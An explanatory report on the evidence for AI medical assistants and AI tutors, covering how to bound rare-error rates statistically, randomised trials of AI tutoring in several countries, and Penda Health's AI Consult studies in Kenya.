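A non-inferiority trial is designed to test safety directly. Before it begins, researchers choose a margin, the largest worsening they would accept. They conclude that the AI is no worse than usual care, within that margin, only if the whole confidence interval lies on the acceptable side of it. A small trial tends to have a wide interval, so it will usually fail this test instead of appearing to show that the AI is safe.

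The Kenyan trial had no such margin. Its interval for treatment failures ran from 13 fewer to 1 more per 1,000 patients, so it would have met a margin of 5 more per 1,000. But a margin chosen after seeing the result is weak evidence, because it is easy to pick one that fits.

Suppose researchers planned a new trial with a margin of one extra hospitalisation or death per 1,000 patients. If the true rate was 3.7 per 1,000 with or without the AI, they would need about 57,000 patients per group before adjusting for clustering. Halving the margin would raise this to about 228,000. The choice of margin depends on how much extra harm people would accept in return for the AI's other benefits, such as lower cost, so it cannot be made on statistical grounds alone.

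A non-inferiority trial can mislead if clinicians ignore the AI. The two groups then receive nearly the same care and have nearly the same results, so the trial may meet its margin without showing what happens when clinicians rely on the advice.

### The 1993 results on software testing

Engineers faced the same problem when computers began to control aircraft. In a 1993 NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a common requirement for such systems, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A system that only just met it would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or about 1.1 million years, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years.

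Fixing faults as they appear does not solve the problem. Butler and Finelli examined an experiment in which the share of inputs that made one program fail dropped from 98% to less than 0.1% as programmers removed its first few bugs. Extrapolating the trend, they found that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs before the program was reliable enough. Finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years, because the bugs that remain in a well-tested program almost never cause a failure.

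Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached the same conclusion about testing in the same year. The formula from Bishop and colleagues gives credit for the possibility that a system has no dangerous fault. An assessor who has no idea of the failure rate, and treats every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely, can predict even less from a clean record. After n clean cases, the chance that the next m will also be clean is

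(n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1)

After 1,000 clean cases, the assessor should give only about a 1 in 2 chance that the next 1,000 will be clean, and about a 1 in 11 chance that the next 10,000 will be. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

Medical assistants are easier to test than flight controls in one respect, because they have fewer chances to fail. A flight control system may process ten inputs a second, while an assistant gives advice a few times an hour. Butler and Finelli calculate that testers could in theory demonstrate extreme reliability in 1.3 years for a system that receives one input a day, if each test took a tenth of a second. But they add that testers must also work out whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. For medical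 advice, this checking takes the most work, as the physician hours in the first table suggest.

### Evidence from outside ordinary testing

An AI medical assistant does not need one-in-a-billion reliability to improve on a tired clinician. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. With enough money, it seems possible to test whether an AI medical assistant makes no more than one serious error in 1,000 or even 10,000 consultations, but ruling out rarer errors requires other kinds of evidence.

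One option is to test on hard cases. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has early signs of meningitis. A clinic would need about 300,000 ordinary visits to see 300 such patients, but it could assemble 300 past cases from hospital records. If the assistant recognised all of them, the rule of three would put its miss rate below 1%. With one such patient per 1,000 visits, that would mean fewer than one missed case per 100,000 visits.

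This method probably yields the most information for the effort of any here, but only if the test cases resemble the patients who will come to the clinic. Cases drawn from hospital records may not, because the records tend to describe an illness after it has become obvious. The method also covers only dangers that somebody has thought of, so it would not reveal an assistant that occasionally recommended a harmful drug to someone with a cold.

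A clinic can also use prior evidence. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that when an event has not yet occurred, analysts should combine the new data with what they already know, because it is "better to be candid than conservative". If similar assistants had given harmful advice in 5 of 100 comparable cases, and a clinic gave that evidence the same weight as its own 100 clean cases, its estimate would be 5 in 200, or 2.5%. The upper bound would be about 4.5%, higher than the 3% from the rule of three. Prior evidence can also be reassuring, but a clinic that uses it only when it is favourable will tend to underestimate the risk.

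The rule of three can also be too pessimistic. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the pessimism compounds when people combine several bounds. For example, a clinic might test five functions on 100 cases each and find no failures. Adding the five 3% bounds gives 15%. But the chance of seeing no failures in all five tests depends on the sum of the five failure rates, so the correct bound on that sum is still about 3%.

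Limits on what the system can do, such as a fixed cap on doses, also reduce what testing has to show. A table of maximum doses for 200 drugs and ten age groups has 2,000 entries, and a pharmacist can check every one. With the cap in place, testers don't have to estimate how often the language model would suggest a tenfold overdose. The cap can't prevent errors such as choosing the wrong drug at a normal dose.

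Using a second AI as the safeguard is harder to justify. Suppose the assistant makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 cases and the checker misses one error in 1,000. Multiplying these rates to get one in a million assumes that the two fail independently. Butler and Finelli reject this calculation for separately written programs because nobody can show by experiment that the programs fail independently at such low rates. If the checker also fails in one in ten of the cases where the assistant does, dangerous errors will get through once in 10,000 cases, a hundred times the calculated rate.

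Finally, clinics can keep checking for errors after the AI is released. At 1,000 visits a day, an error that occurs once in 10,000 visits will happen about every ten days, so ordinary use will produce examples that no affordable test would have found. In their safety review, Agweyu and colleagues recommend that health systems monitor AI throughout its use, much as they monitor new drugs, partly because companies often update their models. *From model failure to system harm* uses the Kenyan studies to argue for separately tracking what the AI recommended, whether the clinician followed it, and what happened to the patient.

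The value of monitoring depends on the share of harms it detects. During Penda's rollout in early 2025, clinicians with AI Consult handled 20,589 visits in the study, and Korom and colleagues report that the company's safety reporting system found no case in which the AI's advice had directly caused harm. If the system would have caught every such case, the upper bound on the rate of such harm is about one in 6,900 visits. But the system relied on staff to notice and report problems, and the bound rises to about one in 690 if it would have caught only one case in ten.

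Monitoring can also begin before anyone sees the advice. Penda ran AI Consult in "shadow mode" for clinicians who did not have the tool, recording the alerts they would have received. A clinic using shadow mode can collect 30,000 real cases in a month without exposing any patient to the AI's mistakes, though someone still has to judge the output.

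## Do AI tutors help students learn?

AI tutors have raised test scores in some trials and made little difference in others. At one American university, classes with access to a tutor got lower grades. The results depend a good deal on what students do with the tutor and whether they take the final test without it.

The best overview is *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a Stanford review in which Walker, Fesler and colleagues (2026) found 52 studies strong enough to show cause and effect. They conclude that students are more likely to learn when they use AI to understand new material than when they have it produce work for them, though neither use helps consistently. The studies do not show whether gains last. Only ten of the 52 involved American schools, according to Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026).

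Many other summaries of the research sound far more confident. *The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess* (Sawchuk, 2026) reports that Patrick O'Neill, of Ivy Tech Community College in Indiana, audited 14 meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies into one average. All 14 concluded that AI improves learning, but none met basic standards for this kind of research. One pooled a study of physical education in primary schools with a study of simulations for medical students, and a few included studies that did not use AI tools. Such an average is of little use, so it is better to look at the main trials individually.

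### Trials with older models

Results from before 2025 are now history, because the models have changed so much. Two trials from that period still shape the debate.

In autumn 2023, 194 Harvard students took one physics lesson with an AI tutor and another in a class where they worked through problems together with an instructor. The researchers randomised the order. On tests straight after the lessons, students averaged 4.4 points with the tutor and 3.6 with the class, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024). Students' gains over what they knew beforehand were about twice as large with the tutor. The lecturers had written the tutor's instructions for each lesson. The tests did not measure how much students remembered later.

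Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published a study in 2025 that tested GPT-4, a model from 2023, as a maths tutor in Türkiye. About 1,000 secondary students practised maths in four 90-minute sessions. Those who used an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did better in practice, but then scored 17% lower than students who had practised without AI on an exam where no one could use it. Another group used a version that drew on teachers' guidance and gave hints instead of answers, and they avoided this drop.

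Early results from Africa were encouraging. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, cite a trial in eleven Ghanaian schools in which two sessions a week with a maths tutor on WhatsApp raised scores by about 0.36 SD. The LearnLM Team, in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, lists the World Bank's trial of after-school lessons in Nigeria among studies suggesting that generative AI can teach effectively.

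### Sierra Leone: the teacher leads

The largest recent gain came from a trial in ordinary maths lessons in Port Loko District, Sierra Leone, between October and December 2025. *Teaching with Gemini* (LearnLM Team and Fab AI, 2026) reports on the trial, which included 1,763 students in 48 classrooms at 12 schools. Within each school and year group, the researchers randomly chose half of the classrooms to use Guided Learning, a mode of Google's Gemini that asks students questions and rarely gives them solutions. The other classrooms had their usual lessons.

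Teachers used Gemini in two of the four maths lessons each week for eight weeks, or 12 hours in all. They began each lesson by explaining its aims. Students then worked in pairs on a shared tablet or computer, the class discussed what they had found, and the teacher summed up. Teachers in both groups had the same one-day training, so the training alone cannot explain a difference between the groups.

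An outside company wrote and ran the tests, and it scored them without knowing which students had used Gemini. The Gemini classes gained 0.258 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move a median student to about the 60th percentile. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.027 to 0.488, so the true effect could be very small or larger than that of most human tutoring.

Google equates the gain in the eight-week trial with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. The equivalent in years is large because, as the same figures imply, students there typically gain only 0.15 to 0.21 SD in a year. The gain in SDs is therefore more useful for a school elsewhere.

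The Gemini classes also had devices, pair work and a new lesson structure, and the other classes had none of these, so the trial cannot show how much students would have gained from the same lessons with ordinary maths software. *Teaching with Gemini* acknowledges this and calls the teachers' contribution as essential as the AI's.

### Britain: a teacher approves every message

The Eedi trial compared AI tutoring with human tutoring more directly. Of its 165 students, 91 got pre-written hints and 74 got live chat. Each time a student in the chat group got a question wrong, the platform randomly assigned either a human tutor to write the replies or LearnLM to draft them for a tutor to approve.

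| Share of students who succeeded | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a tutor's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| First question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

On their second try at a question, students who chatted with a human tutor or LearnLM were more than 25 percentage points ahead of those who read a hint. When they tried a new problem in the next unit, before getting any help, the lead was only 4.5 points for human tutors and 10 for LearnLM. Much of the earlier lead probably came from help with that one question rather than from learning.

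LearnLM's 5.5-point lead over human tutors is uncertain, with an interval from −1.4 to +12.4. The researchers put the probability that LearnLM was really better at 93.6%. Supervised AI seems to have done about as well as experienced teachers working by chat, and possibly better. The trial did not measure the effect of a whole term with one kind of tutor, because the same student could have LearnLM one day and a human the next.

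### Tennessee: help that students seldom asked for

Khanmigo is the AI tutor on Khan Academy, a website where students practise maths. Oreopoulos and Low tested it for two school years in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. In each school, they randomly chose one or two of the three year groups. Students in those year groups who were behind in maths used Khan Academy with Khanmigo in their daily remedial sessions. The other year groups kept their usual remedial teaching, which often included maths software without a chatbot.

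The programme raised maths scores by about 0.06 SD per school year. The estimate was 0.02 in the first year, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.08 in the second, when students practised more. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, prefers a figure of 0.14. That comes from dividing the second-year effect by the share of students still in the remedial programme, since many had caught up and left:

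0.084 ÷ 0.61 ≈ 0.14

The figure of 0.14 is a reasonable estimate of what a full year would do for a student who stays, but it assumes that students who left kept no benefit from the programme. If they kept some, the estimate is too high.

Khanmigo itself probably contributed little. Nearly all the students (96%) tried it at least once, but the typical student sent it a message in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. About 39% of messages were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, and another 24% were clicks on suggested prompts. Only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Some students went off task and asked for jokes or raps.

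The gain per hour of practice, which Oreopoulos and Low estimate at 0.0072 SD, was also about what Khan Academy had produced without AI. Earlier research without Khanmigo found an average gain of 0.0047 SD per hour, rising to 0.0086 in the classes where students mastered skills most efficiently. Among students in the programme, those who mastered more skills made more progress, but chatting more with Khanmigo made no difference once the researchers accounted for mastered skills.

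A separate experiment, summarised by Walker and colleagues, better isolates the chatbot's effect. Oreopoulos and others gave 6,997 American students the same maths practice, with or without an AI tutor. Students with the tutor worked more slowly, finished fewer questions and did no better overall on a later test. This is probably the clearest evidence that adding a chatbot to good practice software does not by itself help much.

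The Tennessee programme may still be good value at about $15 per student per year. But it is weak evidence for AI tutoring, because most of the benefit seems to have come from regular practice at the right level.

### Maryland: lower grades, and hardly anyone used the tool

The University of Maryland built an AI study assistant and tested it in autumn 2025 before offering it to every instructor. Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) report the results for 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*. Liu randomly assigned 15 of the instructors to add the assistant to their classes (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*).

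American universities often split a course into several classes, called sections. Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 SD lower where students had access to the assistant, and participation on the university's learning website was 0.90 SD lower. The difference in grades was 4.12 points out of 100, according to Playtech's *AI la facultate*. Across all the courses, grades were 2.88 points lower with access, but this difference was not statistically significant.

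Only 14.6% of the students with access ever used the assistant. If using it were the whole explanation, the users would have had to lose an average of

4.12 ÷ 0.146 ≈ 28 points

out of 100. That is hard to believe, particularly as about 40% of them used it in only one session. Something else must have lowered the average. The university's provost suggested to Maryland Today, in *Study Suggests More Guidance Needed in Use of AI* (2026), that offering an official assistant may have told students that AI was acceptable, so that they turned to other chatbots instead. Chance could also explain part of it. Instructors mark differently, and with 15 in each group a few strict ones could shift the average.

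The drop in participation is harder to dismiss because it was larger and appeared across all the courses. Students with access still handed in about as much work, about as punctually, so they seem to have cut back more on optional reading and activity than on assignments. The trial is good evidence of what may happen when a university introduces a chatbot with little guidance, but it provides little evidence of how the chatbot affected the few students who used it.

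### Why the results differ

| Trial | Who starts the conversation? | Does the tool give answers? | How much did students use it? | Result on the last measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | The teacher, in lessons | In 2% of messages | 69% of students reached 12 hours | +0.26 SD |
| Eedi, Britain | The platform, after a mistake | No | Every time they needed help | +5.5 points over human tutors, uncertain |
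| Khanmigo, Tennessee | Mostly the student | No | After about one mistake in six | +0.06 SD a year, mostly from practice |
| Maryland | The student | Students mostly asked for answers or explanations | 15% ever used it | −0.37 SD |
| Ordinary GPT-4, Türkiye | The student, in practice sessions | Yes | Four 90-minute sessions | 17% lower exam scores |

The trials took place in very different schools, so the table can only suggest explanations. Students did best where someone else had arranged for them to talk to the AI about a particular problem. In Tennessee, teachers made sure that students practised but left any conversation with the AI up to them. Struggling students often do not know what to ask, and may prefer not to ask at all.

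In two American school districts, children who were supposed to spend an hour a week on an AI reading tutor averaged about two minutes in one district and five in the other, according to the LA School Report. Oreopoulos and Low report that when human tutors encouraged the children, use rose but achievement did not. Robinson, one of the researchers, told Chalkbeat that they "never really got close enough to the dosage needed to find out" whether the tutor worked (*Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem*, 2026).

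In Sierra Leone, each hour with Gemini added about 0.016 SD. If a reading tutor were equally effective, a rough calculation suggests that the planned hour a week would add 0.58 SD over a 36-week school year, which is probably unrealistic. Two minutes a week, or 1.2 hours a year, would add only 0.02 SD, too little for most trials to detect. When schools leave students to use a product on their own, its quality may hardly affect the result. Langreo cites a study in which 40% to 47% of such students never opened the tutor.

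Teachers can raise use by assigning the work. On a maths site called Goblins, teachers choose the problems and an AI tutor can talk students through them aloud. About half of 6,000 students in Deer Valley, Arizona, solved at least two problems a week on the site, but only 6% used it for half an hour a week or more. Barshay reports that the students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher than similar students who used the site less. This was not a randomised trial, so the students who did more problems may have scored higher because they were keener on maths.

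AI can also help human tutors. In a trial first published in 2024, showing tutors AI suggestions during online maths sessions raised the share of students who mastered a topic by four percentage points, and the least experienced tutors improved most. It helps that students still have a person to answer to. According to the Stanford brief that Langreo reports on, tools that assist tutors have produced the strongest results so far.

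### Should an AI tutor give the answer?

The Turkish trial is the best-known evidence for tutors that withhold answers. But in another study that Walker and colleagues summarise, 199 American college students did better when GPT-5 gave them the correct answer with an explanation straight away than when it offered encouragement and hints first.

The two results may be compatible. The American students got feedback on work they had already attempted, while the students in Türkiye could ask for the solution before trying anything and so finish the practice without doing much maths. If timing is what matters, a tutor should make sure the student has tried the problem before explaining the answer, but should not keep giving hints indefinitely. The American study was small and recruited adults online, so schools should not rely on it too heavily.

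Tutors in the Eedi trial said that LearnLM sometimes kept asking a student to explain an answer after the student had understood and wanted to move on.

### Good work with the tutor, weak work without it

Suppose two students are equally good at fractions. One practises with a chatbot and gets 9 out of 10 on the homework, then 5 out of 10 on a test taken alone. The other practises without AI and gets 6 on the homework and 7 on the test. The chatbot's apparent effect is a gain of three marks on the homework but a loss of two on the test.

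These marks are invented, but several studies in the Stanford review show the same pattern:

- Brazilian undergraduates prepared a presentation in 3.2 hours with ChatGPT and 5.8 hours without it. On a surprise test 45 days later, those who had used ChatGPT scored lower. Spending less time on the subject may explain much of this.
- Novice and intermediate programmers did better on a task with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, than with a human partner. About a week later, working alone, they did no better, and their scores had fallen further.
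- Teaching assistants who used AI gave students more feedback of better quality, and the students' revised essays scored higher. The students did not do significantly better on a later test.

The problem also appears outside experiments. One study examined 3.2 million answers on ALEKS, a maths platform used from primary school to college. After ChatGPT came out, older students spent less time on problems they could easily paste into a chatbot than on problems built around graphs. On later supervised questions, their odds of answering the pasteable problems correctly fell by about 25% relative to the graph problems. Nobody randomised who used ChatGPT, so other changes may have contributed, but an effect this large would matter more than most of the gains in the trials.

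American undergraduates who used AI to study an unfamiliar technical topic knew more about it a week later than those who used ordinary resources. Students who mainly asked AI for explanations kept more of their gains than those who had it draft their essays. But the students chose how to use it, so diligence may explain the difference if more diligent students tended to ask for explanations.

Students are poor judges of how much AI tutors help them learn. In a trial with 344 students in England aged 14 and 15, those who took notes on a text understood and remembered it better than those who only discussed it with a chatbot. The students preferred the chatbot and thought it had helped them more.

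### Accurate answers do not make a good tutor

An AI tutor should get its facts right, because a confident wrong explanation can mislead a student for weeks. But once a tutor is accurate enough to use, its error rate is a poor predictor of how much students will learn.

In a trial in Taiwan, 770 secondary students used the same GPT-4o-based tutor during a five-month Python course. Half got practice problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. For the others, the system chose each problem based on how the student had been working. On a certification test without AI, the students with the personalised order scored 0.15 standard deviations higher. Both groups had the same tutor, so its accuracy cannot explain the difference. Walker and colleagues mention greater engagement as a possible reason. The trial had no group without the tutor, so it does not show whether having the tutor was better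 than having none.

In the Eedi trial, tutors changed about a quarter of LearnLM's drafts, though only five contained factual errors. The most common reason, given for 44% of changes, was to adjust the pace so that the student did not become exasperated. Another 20% of changes were to the tone. A test that counted only errors would have given LearnLM nearly full marks and missed most of what experienced teachers wanted to improve.

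Accuracy can even make a chatbot more harmful to students who use it to avoid work, because wrong answers would soon give them away.

### Who gains most?

In Sierra Leone, stronger students gained more, with the benefit rising by 0.195 SD for each SD in starting score. If the average student gained 0.258 SD, a student who started one SD above average would gain about 0.45 SD, and one who started one SD below would gain about 0.06 SD. A school that adopted Gemini to help its weakest students might therefore raise its average score while hardly helping those students. The LearnLM Team suspects that motivation, reading ability and experience with computers held weaker students back.

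In Maryland, the estimated fall in grades was larger among students who were the first in their families to attend university.

This pattern does not hold everywhere. In Taiwan, personalising the order of problems helped beginners and students at lower-ranked schools most. In the Tennessee trial, where all the students were behind in maths, the researchers found no clear differences between groups, although fairly large ones could have gone undetected. Walker and colleagues conclude that nobody yet knows whether AI widens or narrows the gaps between students. A school can find out for itself by analysing results separately for students who started with low, middling and high scores.

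### How far to trust these trials

Google helped run the Sierra Leone and Eedi trials, which tested its own models. In Sierra Leone, the researchers reduced the risk of bias by registering their analysis in advance and hiring an outside company for the tests. The Eedi trial was explicitly exploratory and measured learning with questions on Eedi's own platform. Khan Academy advised the Tennessee researchers on its platform and provided data, but says it did not design or run the study. This independent study also had the smaller result, but the students and schools were so different that this may have nothing to do with who ran the trial. The University of Maryland deserves credit for publishing a bad result about a tool it had built.

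The Sierra Leone result may also leave out almost a fifth of the students. The trial enrolled 1,763, but Walker and colleagues list a sample of 1,423, and the other 340 may have had no usable scores. Their absence could bias the result if, for example, weak students missed the final test more often in one group than in the other.

Most of the trials were short. The Eedi trial lasted seven weeks and the one in Sierra Leone about two months, and neither tested students again later. Teachers in Sierra Leone said that students rushed to class for the Gemini lessons. Some of that excitement may wear off, especially for students who had rarely used a tablet. Tennessee's trial lasted two years, so it is much more informative about ordinary use. But Khan Academy uses scores from the main test there, MAP, to choose each student's exercises, so the practice may suit that test unusually well. Results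 from Tennessee's own state exam, which is not used to choose exercises, are still to come.

Students in the Sierra Leone trial used Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first six weeks and Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three, after Google updated the app on 18 November. The final score combines both periods, so it cannot show whether the newer model taught better or worse. The LearnLM Team defends this as realistic, because schools use whatever version is current. That defence is fair if the trial is meant to test whether this way of running a lesson works. A school that wants to know how well a particular version teaches would need to test it again, ideally with the same lessons and a test that students take without the tutor.

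## Do AI medical assistants help patients in clinics with few doctors?

AI assistants have helped clinicians write treatment plans that other doctors rate more highly, but the largest randomised trial did not show that patients recovered more often. Much of the best evidence comes from Penda Health in Kenya, where researchers have run two large studies of an AI assistant called AI Consult.

### How AI Consult works

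Penda first tried a simpler approach, building fixed decision trees for some common conditions into its electronic record in 2019 and 2020. Korom and colleagues report that adherence to national guidelines rose from 40% to over 90% within a year, though other quality work at the time also helped. But decision trees cover only the conditions programmed into them. The first version of AI Consult could comment on any illness, but clinicians had to press a button for its advice and did so in only about 60% of visits.

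In the current version, each time a clinical officer fills in one part of the record and clicks away from it, the software automatically sends everything entered so far to GPT-4o, which usually replies within a few seconds. Penda took several attempts to get the timing right. It first intended to run the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient, and taking it back was awkward.

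The table shows the five points at which the check runs, with an example from Penda's instructions of something that should produce a red alert.

| What the officer has just entered | Example of a red alert |
|---|---|
| Symptoms and vital signs | A child has difficulty breathing, but the record has no respiratory rate |
| History and examination | A four-year-old has a high fever and severe headache, but nobody has checked for a stiff neck |
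| Tests | A woman has severe chest pain spreading to her left arm, but the only test ordered is a stool test |
| Diagnosis | A blood test shows anaemia, but the list of diagnoses omits it |
| Treatment | A severely dehydrated two-year-old is due to get only paracetamol |

A green result appears as a tick, which Penda added because clinicians who saw nothing would wait in case an alert was coming. A yellow result appears as a bell, which the officer can click or ignore. A red result opens a pop-up that the officer has to acknowledge before continuing.

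Penda adapts a general-purpose model to Kenya through the prompt, the written instructions sent to the model with each request. The prompt summarizes local guidelines. For example, it lists nitrofurantoin as a suitable first drug for a urinary infection and advises against cotrimoxazole because that drug is used in managing tuberculosis. It also explains that Zefcolin, which sounds like an antibiotic, is a cough syrup. The model should not mark an officer down for omitting a scan that only a hospital could do. Some clinicians still wanted the model to follow Kenyan guidelines more closely, including those for meningitis and heart attacks.

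In one visit, an officer saw a two-year-old who had been vomiting and diagnosed bacterial tonsillitis. A blood test showed a low haemoglobin level of 9.9 g/dL, but the diagnosis did not mention it. AI Consult gave a red alert, and the officer added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnosis.

After acknowledging an alert, the officer can still leave the plan as it was, which matters because the model is sometimes wrong. One clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections, even after noting that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down.

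### The 2025 quality study

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The study included 106 clinicians, 57 with the AI and 49 without. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, although their two groups add up to 39,579. The 108 physicians who rated a sample of the records, 29 of them from Kenya, did not know which clinicians had the AI.

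The 16% reduction in diagnostic errors and the 13% reduction in treatment errors come from the main part of the study, from March onwards. Adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians barely changed them.

The percentages do not show how common errors were. Korom and colleagues estimate that AI Consult prevented one treatment error for every 13.9 visits. If that was 12.7% of all treatment errors, the error rate without the AI must have been

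1 ÷ (13.9 × 0.127) ≈ 57%

and the rate with it about 49%. The same calculation for diagnosis gives a fall from about 35% to 29%. AI Consult therefore prevented many errors but left far more in place. Many of them were probably minor, since the physicians' scale counted an unnecessarily broad antibiotic as an error.

Patients reported no clear benefit. When Penda's staff phoned them about a week after the visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. Chance could easily explain this difference. Only about 39% of patients answered, and the study was too small to detect an effect of this size reliably.

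The AI appeared to help more after Penda started coaching clinicians and showing them how their responses to red alerts compared with their colleagues'. Treatment errors were only 4% lower in the first month, before the coaching. But the estimates for the two periods overlap, and Penda also made the software faster during the first month, so the coaching may not explain the whole difference.

OpenAI paid for the study, helped with the analysis and writing, and selected the physicians who rated the visits. Most of the other authors worked for Penda. Random assignment and blind rating make the result more credible, but people with less stake in the outcome still needed to test it.

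### The 2026 randomised trial

That test began on 22 April 2025, four days after the quality study ended. The Gates Foundation funded it and PATH, a global health nonprofit, sponsored it. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical help, but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. Two authors held stock options in Penda. The results appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2026.

Agweyu and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers and enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics. The main analysis included 9,347 of these patients. Research assistants phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit, without knowing which were in the AI group. Two Kenyan family physicians then independently judged whether each problem that came up was a treatment failure. This could mean that the patient had come back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or hospital care, suffered from a missed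 diagnosis or unsuitable prescription, or died.

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the AI (2.2%) than without it (2.0%). After adjustment, the odds of failure were lower with the AI (odds ratio 0.77), but this result is compatible with no effect.

### How the two results can point in opposite directions

Suppose two clinics take part in a trial. Clinic A sees sicker patients, and more of its patients happen to be in the AI group.

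| | Treatment failures with AI | Treatment failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 75 of 2,500 (3.0%) | 60 of 1,500 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 12 of 1,500 (0.8%) | 25 of 2,500 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 87 of 4,000 (2.2%) | 85 of 4,000 (2.1%) |

Patients do better with the AI at both clinics, yet the AI group has more failures overall because most of its patients attend the clinic where failures are common. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Comparing patients within each clinic and then combining the two comparisons gives an odds ratio of about 0.75.

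The real trial was uneven enough for something like this to happen. At the Kawangware clinic, for example, the AI group had 329 patients and the other group had 24. Differences between officers can have the same effect. If an officer in the AI group saw many patients who were already likely to return, their return visits would raise the AI group's raw rate even if the AI had not caused them.

The adjusted ratio is therefore probably the better estimate of the AI's effect, but it is uncertain. The whole trial had 196 treatment failures, fewer than two per officer, so the statistical model had little information for distinguishing clinics where failure was more likely from clinics that had more failures by chance. The estimates favoured the AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, but these are not 14 independent confirmations, because the method moves each clinic's estimate towards the overall average,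 especially where there are few patients.

The AI group had 102 treatment failures, but a reader of NPR's "23% decrease in treatment failures" would reasonably think it had about 73. NPR did add that the decrease was not statistically significant and that the study had found no evidence of better outcomes. But it attributed the lack of significance to the small number of failures, which makes the decrease sound real but hard to prove. It would have been clearer to report that failures were about equally common in both groups, and that after adjustment the AI might have reduced them considerably, made no difference, or increased them slightly.

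### Better ratings, but little change in specific decisions

The process outcomes were more encouraging. The family physicians rated 2,000 records, and those from the AI group tended to score higher, with odds ratios of 1.74 for an appropriate diagnosis and 1.71 for an appropriate treatment plan. If half of the treatment plans written without AI met a given standard, an odds ratio of 1.71 would mean that about 63% of those written with AI met it.

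Agweyu and colleagues also counted what officers did about several common problems.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with fever who got the right decision about antibiotics | 46% | 42% |
| Patients with a new diagnosis of high blood pressure | 5.5% | 4.7% |
| Those newly diagnosed who started treatment for it | 24% | 17% |
| Eligible young children diagnosed with malnutrition | 36% | 38% |
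| Patients at risk of diabetes who had a test for it | 5.8% | 5.1% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, and some of the groups were small. The fever comparison included only 315 patients. But the blood pressure comparison included about 2,800 patients in each group, and its confidence interval rules out an increase of more than 8% in the odds of a new diagnosis. If AI Consult had made officers much better at finding illness, this is one of the comparisons that should have shown it.

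The AI may have improved decisions that the researchers did not count separately, and it may also have improved the notes more than the care. The physicians who rated the records had not seen the patients, and the study in Kano showed that doctors can judge a plan quite differently when they have seen the patient.

### Four cents a patient

Running the model cost an average of four US cents per patient. After adjustment, antibiotic spending was about 15 cents per patient lower in the AI group (interval 4 to 25 cents). Over Penda's 400,000 visits a year, that would save about $60,000, while the model would cost $16,000. At the low end of the interval, the savings would only just cover the cost of the model.

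This saving is uncertain. The researchers chose to analyse costs after the trial had finished, and they looked at several types of medicine, which makes a chance difference more likely. The four cents also exclude the cost of building the software into the clinic's records, training staff and maintaining the system. And a clinic may have to pay for the AI while its patients or their insurers keep the savings on medicine.

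Officers prescribed antibiotics to 76% of patients with fever in the AI group and 79% in the other group, which is not a clear difference. NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre attributes the savings to more cost-conscious prescribing. Cheaper antibiotics save money, but they don't reduce antibiotic resistance unless officers also prescribe fewer of them.

### Why did patients not clearly benefit?

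Most of the trial's patients were going to recover anyway. Alastair Denniston, a co-author, points out that much of primary care deals with illnesses that pass on their own, where even much better reasoning may change little for the patient. A child with a cold usually recovers whether the officer's plan is excellent or poor. The trial also excluded, for good reasons, patients who needed emergency treatment or immediate referral, who include some of those for whom a better decision might have mattered most.

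A rough calculation shows how a real improvement could be too small for the trial to detect. In the quality study, AI Consult appeared to prevent about 7 treatment errors per 100 visits. If one in 50 of those errors would have led to a treatment failure within two weeks, the AI would prevent 1.4 failures per 1,000 patients, reducing the rate from 2.0% to about 1.9%. A trial would need well over 100,000 patients to detect that reliably. The one-in-50 figure is a guess, but it would have to be several times higher for a trial of this size to have had a good chance of detecting the benefit.

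The researchers suggest that Penda's high standards may have left less room for improvement, because the company already audits its clinicians and gives them regular feedback. This explanation is only partly convincing, since physicians in the quality study found treatment errors in more than half of the visits without AI. Either many of those errors made little difference to patients, or the harm took longer than two weeks to appear.

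Longer follow-up could help settle which. Untreated high blood pressure may cause no symptoms for years before it leads to a stroke, and a phone call after 14 days would miss the stroke. But longer follow-up can reveal a benefit only if the AI changed the patient's care. Officers with AI Consult did not diagnose or treat high blood pressure more often than those without it, so fewer strokes among their patients would be surprising.

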